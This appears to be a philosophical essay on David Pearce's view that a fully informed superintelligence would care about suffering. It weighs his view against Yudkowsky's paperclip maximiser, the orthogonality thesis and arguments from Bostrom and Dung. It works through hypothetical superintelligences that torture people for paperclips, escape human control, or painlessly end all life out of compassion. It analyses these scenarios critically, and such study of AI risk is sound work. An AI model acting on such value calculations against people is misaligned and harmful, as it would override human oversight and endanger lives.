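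In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Sinhababu asks what everyone should feel, without appealing to reasons for action. By "everyone" he means every possible being with moral feelings. He relies on the argument described earlier, that what is good should please everyone and that pleasure can accurately represent only pleasure. He supports the claim about accuracy with cases in which accuracy means resemblance. "Vroom" sounds like a car and "oink" doesn't, and someone who feels sad on behalf of a happy friend has misread the friend. Similarly, only an unpleasant feeling can accurately represent the cow's agony, so everyone should feel bad about it. Pearce could use this theory to support what he told the man who burned ants.

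Not all accurate experiences resemble their objects, though. Sinhababu accepts that humans and aliens might see lemons in different colours and both be right. He rejects a similar account of moral feelings because it would allow aliens to be right to delight in famine. But this assumes that moral truth is the same for everyone, which a Humean doubts. Jane can also escape the argument by having no feelings about the cow, since she would then have no inaccurate ones. And Sinhababu doesn't think that moral beliefs move anyone to act without a desire, so his view doesn't support Pearce's claim that understanding agony is enough to motivate people.

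### People who don't mind pain

Pearce means his pleasure-pain axis to apply to every creature that can suffer, and he argues that this includes masochists, even though they seek out pain. Painful stimuli, he says, can make a masochist's brain release its own opioids, which feel very good. He predicts that masochists given a drug that blocks these opioids would stop enjoying the stimuli. If so, masochists like pleasure as other people do, and like certain painful stimuli because they produce it.

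A reader of the 2013 thread said that the needle at a blood donation clinic hurt but didn't disturb him at all, and suggested that pain might feel different to him than to Pearce. Pearce accepted that experiences vary, but said that nobody enjoys being waterboarded or panicking uncontrollably. The reader answered that this shows only that everyone's panic is unwelcome, not that it feels the same to everyone. Pearce's view is compatible with that point, because his axis measures how bad an experience feels and allows its other qualities to differ.

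People also value pain as a way to atone or to show courage. *Conceptualizing suffering and pain* is right that these benefits depend on the pain being unpleasant.

According to *Conceptualizing suffering and pain*, the only convincing argument against the view that pain is unpleasant is pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients report pain but don't mind it. *Pain asymbolia*, a German article on the condition, credits the physician Paul Schilder with first describing it, in eleven cases between 1928 and 1930. One patient, whose case Gerrans quotes, barely reacted when doctors pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects, and never tried to avoid the doctors.

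Researchers disagree about what these patients have lost. On one account, they still have the sensation of pain but have lost the emotional response that makes it distressing. This account is consistent with Pearce's view, because the patients' pain would then have little or no negative hedonic tone, and he never claimed that the bare sensation was bad.

The philosopher Colin Klein proposed instead that the pain no longer feels like the patient's own. This is more awkward for Pearce, because if a pain has to feel like mine before it troubles me, its badness may depend on a relation to a particular self. That makes it harder to argue, as Rachels does, that it doesn't matter whose pain it is. Pearce could reply that a pain nobody feels as their own isn't agony, and that the cow certainly feels her pain as her own. Gerrans tries to reconcile the two accounts by arguing that the brain models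 the self at several levels, and that bodily signals become distressing when the brain treats them as significant for that self.

Pearce goes further in the 2025 interview and says that aliens shaped by natural selection couldn't have an inverted pain-pleasure axis. If he means that no creature could find agony pleasant, this is true by definition, since an experience that felt pleasant wouldn't be agony. The claim is more interesting if he means that no species would evolve to feel agony when it eats and bliss when it is injured. He is probably right about that, since such creatures would presumably avoid food, seek out injuries and die young.

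But this assumes that agony repels and bliss attracts. In the 1995 chapter on HedWeb, Pearce imagines bodies that behave just as ours do while their experiences are "along for the ride". Natural selection couldn't eliminate an inverted pleasure-pain axis in such creatures, because their feelings wouldn't affect what they did. Even if every evolved creature hates its own agony, it doesn't follow that any of them has a reason to care about another's.

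### Hitler's inner demons

Hitler is the hardest case for Pearce's 1995 theory, partly because his sincere convictions seem to create value. His victims found the persecution abominable, and if his judgement and theirs are both true, the theory seems to contradict itself.

Pearce answers with a fable based on a real sleep disorder, in which the paralysis that normally accompanies dreaming fails and people act out their dreams. He imagines a world where everyone has this disorder and nobody ever wakes up. At first the dreams match the sleepers' surroundings only by chance, but natural selection favours the sleepers whose dreams match best. After millions of years the match is so good that the sleepers build skyscrapers and particle accelerators without knowing it. Each believes he is talking to other people, though he only ever meets figures in his own dream.

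One of the sleepers is a counterpart of Hitler. He dreams that he is heroically fighting evil figures, but his sleeping body acts out the fight and more than fifty million people die. Pearce thinks waking perception works in much the same way, so the real Hitler and his victims didn't contradict each other, since each was judging figures in a different simulation. Hitler's actions were wrong because of their effect on people outside his simulation.

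Pearce admits that the argument fails if Hitler perceived his victims directly, or if his thoughts were about Jewish people in the outside world. The argument therefore depends heavily on one disputed theory of perception. That theory would also mean that an abolitionist and a slaveholder never really disagree about slavery, because each is talking about a simulation in their own mind.

The fable also undermines the case for the cow. When Pearce says that her agony matters, he means the real cow, not a figure in his own head. He can explain how he thinks about her by saying that people infer the existence of a world they can't perceive. But then he must accept that Hitler could think about real Jewish people in the same way, and that Hitler's judgement that they were evil was a false judgement about those people rather than about figures in a dream.

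Pearce's later, purely hedonic view no longer depends on the fable, but it still counts a persecutor's pleasure. Suppose a prisoner suffers exactly the same torture in two worlds, but the torturer enjoys his work in one and feels neither pleasure nor pain in the other. Because the suffering is equal, the worlds are ranked by happiness under the lexical rule, so the one with the happy torturer is better. Pearce could say that a torturer who enjoys his work is more likely to torture again, but that risk to future prisoners doesn't change the ranking of these two worlds.

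## Would a fully informed superintelligence have to care about suffering?

Jane can know that the cow suffers and still order the hamburger. Pearce thinks she can do this only because she knows about the suffering without feeling it. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes a mind without that limitation, which Pearce calls a full-spectrum superintelligence. It would master the formal description of the world, as physicists and programmers try to do, and also know what every kind of experience feels like.

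Pearce considers the objection that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. He replies that knowledge of this kind comes in degrees. A sociopath represents the fact that his victim is in pain but represents the pain itself poorly, much as a colour-blind person can know the wavelength of red light without seeing red as others do. A mind would have to feel agony to represent it fully. A full-spectrum superintelligence would represent everybody's experiences fully, so it would feel their agony, and Pearce concludes that it couldn't wantonly hurt anyone.

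Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel on their own bodies what they see happening to someone else's. If you cut yourself in front of a mirror-touch synaesthete, Pearce says, she is liable to feel a stab of pain as sharp as yours. He imagines a superintelligence with a much wider version of this ability, which would let it understand your thoughts and feelings better than you do.

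But someone who feels your pain has a reason to make her own feeling stop, and helping you is only one way to do that. She could look away or take a painkiller. A superintelligence could presumably switch off the mirroring. It would then no longer be full-spectrum, but Pearce needs to explain why it would mind. It could also kill people under anaesthetic, which would leave no pain to mirror.

Pearce himself doubts that access to other minds makes people kinder. He predicts that if brain scanners let people read one another's thoughts, most would find it traumatic because so many human thoughts are ill-natured. He expects a superintelligence to do better because it would be free of the illusion that it is the centre of the world. His argument therefore depends mostly on impartiality, which Jane's case showed is hard to derive from knowledge.

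G Gordon Worley III raised a different objection in a 2019 comment on an online excerpt from Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*. He pointed out that humans understand others by reusing the machinery that runs their own minds, but a machine might not. Just as engineers can predict when a bridge will collapse using equations that are nothing like a bridge, a machine might predict that someone will scream in pain without feeling any pain itself.

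Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, a friend of Pearce's who studies consciousness, replied that full-spectrum intelligence is different from causal power. He agreed that an AI with no feelings could take over the world, but said it wouldn't understand every subjective point of view. This answer protects Pearce's claim by limiting it to minds that feel what others feel, so the claim no longer predicts what the most powerful machines will do.

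### The paperclip fetishist and the paperclip maximiser

In 2013 Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about a paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Pearce began by asking how paperclips could come to matter so much to anyone. He described a man whom experimenters turn into a paperclip fanatic, using conditioning, indoctrination and electrodes in his brain's reward and punishment centres, so that paperclips seem sublime to him.

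Pearce then explained how to cure him. The man's cortex represents the paperclips, but they seem valuable only because of its connections to the limbic system, the deeper brain structures that Pearce calls the engine of felt value. If a surgeon cuts those connections, or drugs block the man's dopamine and opioid receptors, he will see only bits of bent wire. A sufficiently intelligent fanatic would learn enough neuroscience to realise this for himself. Pearce thinks agony is different, because its badness doesn't depend on anything outside it.

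This is a plausible account of an obsession, but the same reasoning may lead to implausible conclusions in other cases. The same drugs might well dull a mother's love for her daughter, and few mothers would conclude that they had only ever valued the pleasure it gave them.

Yudkowsky answered that a paperclip maximiser is nothing like the fanatic. It has an accurate model of what its actions would lead to, and for each action *a* it calculates the expected number of paperclips:

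E(a) = Σ P(s | a) × N(s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to future *s*, and N(s) is the number of paperclips in that future. The machine takes the action with the highest total. If one plan has a 50% chance of producing 1,000 paperclips and otherwise produces none, its score is 500, so the machine chooses it over a plan certain to produce 400. Pleasure doesn't appear in the calculation, so there is no reward chemistry for a drug to block. Yudkowsky argued that Pearce could rule out such a machine only by showing that no superintelligence could work out how many paperclips each action would produce.

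Pearce objected that the paperclipper would be ignorant of a basic feature of the natural world. He compared it to someone building a perpetual motion machine who supposedly "could" grasp the second law of thermodynamics, but who would stop if he really grasped it. Pearce wondered whether the paperclipper was superintelligent at all or "just polymorphic malware". Another participant compared it instead to a microchip engineer who could learn about Cubist painting but has no reason to.

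The better comparison is with an engineer trying to build a perpetual motion machine. If he understands the second law of thermodynamics, he knows that his own project will fail, whereas a paperclip maximiser that knows how agony feels doesn't learn from this that it will make fewer paperclips.

Yudkowsky also denied that the maximiser would lack any knowledge that mattered, since it could predict exactly how much Pearce would want happiness and what he would write about it. He added that if knowing a feeling means being moved by it, then Pearce doesn't know what it is like to be a sentient paperclip maximiser, because that knowledge would compel him to make paperclips. Pearce responded by suggesting that a new module could be added to the human brain, much as people might one day add one to find out what echolocation is like for a bat. But he expected anyone who did this to still feel pleasure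 and pain.

### Can a mind know agony and not mind it?

Rob Bensinger, who also took part, pointed out that Pearce and Yudkowsky were conflating the question of whether someone can be in agony without being moved to end it with the question of whether a mind has to feel a state to know everything about it. Pearce's argument works only if the answer to the first is no and the answer to the second is yes.

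Pearce has a stronger case for the first. The philosopher David Lewis imagined "mad pain", which feels like ordinary pain but has none of its usual effects, and some people deny that such a state would be pain at all. Pearce likewise said that being disturbing is intrinsic to extreme distress. But he had also told Yudkowsky that bliss can occur without any motivation, so he has to explain why the feeling of agony can't occur without an urge to escape it.

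On the second question, Bensinger suggested that a mind might represent another's experience without having it, or might use one kind of experience to represent a different kind. Nobody knows whether either method could capture everything about agony. But Yudkowsky's machine needs only enough knowledge to predict and manipulate people, which is a much lower standard.

Even a machine that contained agony might not act on it. Several participants noted that a very detailed simulation of a suffering person might itself suffer, but the machine's behavior wouldn't change unless the simulation had some control over its plans. One of them compared this to painting "suffering is wrong" on a rock and throwing it, since the words wouldn't make the rock swerve to avoid someone's head. Pearce would probably say that a simulation without that control isn't part of the mind doing the planning. So his argument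 requires the agony to belong to the same subject that makes the decisions.

### An agent that feels pain but prefers paperclips

Suppose it does. One participant proposed an agent that feels pleasure and pain but cares a million times more about paperclips. To see how it would behave, let C be the number of paperclips it makes and A the units of agony it feels, including agony it mirrors from others. It ranks outcomes by this score:

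U = 1,000,000 × C − A

Suppose the agent's score rises by 1,000,000 for each paperclip and falls by 100,000 for each day of unbearable agony. The agent can make one extra paperclip by torturing nine people for a day each, and it will feel everything they feel. Its score would change by 1,000,000 − 900,000 = +100,000, so it goes ahead. With eleven victims, the change would be 1,000,000 − 1,100,000 = −100,000, so it refuses. If it can make the paperclip without hurting anyone, it will always do that instead.

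This agent fits Pearce's description well. It feels its victims' pain as its own and always counts that pain against a plan. It never hurts anyone wantonly, but it does hurt people when doing so produces enough paperclips to outweigh their pain.

Pearce said that even a paperclipper couldn't be indifferent to agony, but a paperclipper could give agony some weight and still accept a day of it in exchange for a ninth of a paperclip. To rule this out, he needs the stronger claim that agony outranks everything else for anyone who really understands it. He did speak of agony so bad that one would end the world to stop it, and on that view, an agent willing to make the trade hasn't felt such agony. Extreme pain does seem to drive out most other concerns while it lasts. Yet some prisoners have endured torture rather than betray their friends, and nobody would say that they didn't understand what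 they were going through. Pearce himself asked how a mind with two scales of value would choose between them, and admitted that he was floundering.

Later in the exchange, Pearce also conceded that there is "no guarantee" that a greater capacity to take others' perspectives will lead to matching action. His example was factory farming, which had kept growing even as people became more concerned about animals. He still expected rational beings with a pleasure-pain axis to phase out suffering, but that is a forecast about what they would tend to do. He also said that if a superintelligent paperclipper is feasible, the orthogonality thesis is most likely true.

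### Does the orthogonality thesis depend on anti-realism?

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce traces the paperclip scenario to anti-realist metaethics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. He says researchers there assume that value judgements can't be true or false, so an agent's ultimate goals are arbitrary.

Yudkowsky thinks moral judgements can be true. He told Pearce in 2013 that their truth depends on physical facts together with a logical standard that words like "better" pick out. A paperclip maximiser could apply this standard correctly and see that it was making the world worse without caring, just as Yudkowsky can work out which of two plans produces more paperclips without preferring that plan. The only moral realism he rejected was the claim that there are moral facts that would motivate every possible mind.

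Bostrom (2012, *The Superintelligent Will*) goes further and argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if such moral facts exist. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The Humean view of motivation supports his thesis, but he doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, such as a preference for paperclips. It might also be highly intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. And if moral facts do motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, a machine could still be a superb planner but lack the faculty needed to comprehend them.

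Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that is especially awkward for Pearce. A man cares about his pleasures and pains normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather face great suffering next Tuesday than the mildest pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the suffering as much as anybody would. Parfit considers him irrational, and Bostrom replies that he could still be very intelligent. The man also seems to know how agony feels, since he may have been through it on many Tuesdays. If such a man is possible, knowing how agony feels doesn't guarantee that someone will try to prevent it, even when it will be his own.

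In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers an argument whose assumptions are as favourable as possible to Pearce's side. They are that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Dung replies that the last assumption is about what counts as a sincere judgement. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, philosophers who accept the assumption will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this doesn't make the superintelligence any less dangerous.

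The same reply works against Pearce. He could insist that a mind must care about suffering to fully understand it. Any mind that fully understood suffering would then care about it, but only because of how he had defined understanding, and nobody could infer from a machine's abilities that it understood suffering in this sense.

Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about the thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. "Genuine moral agent" limits this claim much as "full-spectrum" limits Pearce's, because a machine could be very powerful without being a genuine moral agent.

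Dung offers some evidence from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, they choose a reward and the system learns to get more of it. The system can become very skilled at pursuing a pointless goal, such as going round in circles to collect points in a game. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward, and this seems the right place for doubt.

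### Why Pearce doesn't expect a paperclip catastrophe

Pearce thinks the binding problem prevents today's kind of computer from becoming a full-spectrum superintelligence. Different parts of the brain process colour, shape and movement, yet a person sees a single red ball rolling past. Pearce asks how billions of separate neurons could produce one unified experience, when more than a billion people in China don't form a single mind.

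Pearce believes that no ordinary digital computer could unite separate experiences into one mind. In his interview with Joy, he imagines replacing every 1 and 0 in a program with a speck of experience. Running the program would only rearrange the specks, however fast or complicated it was, and would not produce a mind. He thinks brains unite experience through quantum superposition, in which apparently separate states form a single physical state. He calls a computer without this unity a digital zombie, a system that behaves intelligently but feels nothing.

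Pearce acknowledges that this is a minority view. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that the brain's warmth destroys large-scale quantum states within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which most researchers consider far too short to be useful. Pearce suggests that experience could consist of a very rapid succession of these states, and he proposes an experiment to look for their signature in the nervous system. Until someone finds it, the puzzle about neurons gives us more reason to be uncertain about which machines can feel than to be confident that computers can't.

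Pearce's optimism about AI in the 2025 interview depends on this theory. He predicts "no zombie putsch or paperclip explosion", but doesn't suggest that AI systems will come to care about suffering. He calls digital zombies "invincibly ignorant" of how bad suffering is, though he expects them to argue for abolishing it more convincingly than he can.

Zombie superintelligences could be dangerous despite this ignorance. Pearce says in the same interview that one could optimise the world for hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible, or for dolorium, its equivalent for misery, without any idea what it was doing. A machine capable of that could presumably fill the world with paperclips instead. Pearce says that his view of value runs counter to the orthogonality thesis, but his zombies illustrate that thesis.

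In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce compares software escaping human control to characters in a video game persuading the player to build physical copies of them. The AI agents of 2026 don't need to persuade anyone in this way, because people already let them write and run code on real networks, where they often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. If Pearce is right that these agents feel nothing, a system can plan and act in the world without feelings.

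### Friendly to sentience, but not to humans

A superintelligence that cared about all sentient beings might still be bad for humanity. Pearce thinks the phrase "human-friendly superintelligence" may one day sound as strange as "Aryan-friendly superintelligence". He points out that a factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler. He doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to survive in their present form. He says it might turn a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel". Pearce doesn't count that as wanton harm, but many people would describe it as being killed and replaced.

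Pearce also warned in 2012 that idealists are more likely to wipe out humanity than misanthropes are. He included compassionate negative utilitarians with expertise in bioweapons or AI among the possible culprits. He hopes a superintelligence would be compassionate, but by his own account compassion is also a possible motive for ending the world.

A universe of nothing but paperclips contains no suffering, so Pearce's lexical rule ranks it above any world that has some. A blissful universe without suffering would be better still, but Pearce expects suffering to last at least several more centuries before humanity achieves one. A superintelligence that shared his values and could end all life painlessly tomorrow would have to count the suffering in those centuries as a reason not to wait, and no amount of later bliss could outweigh it.
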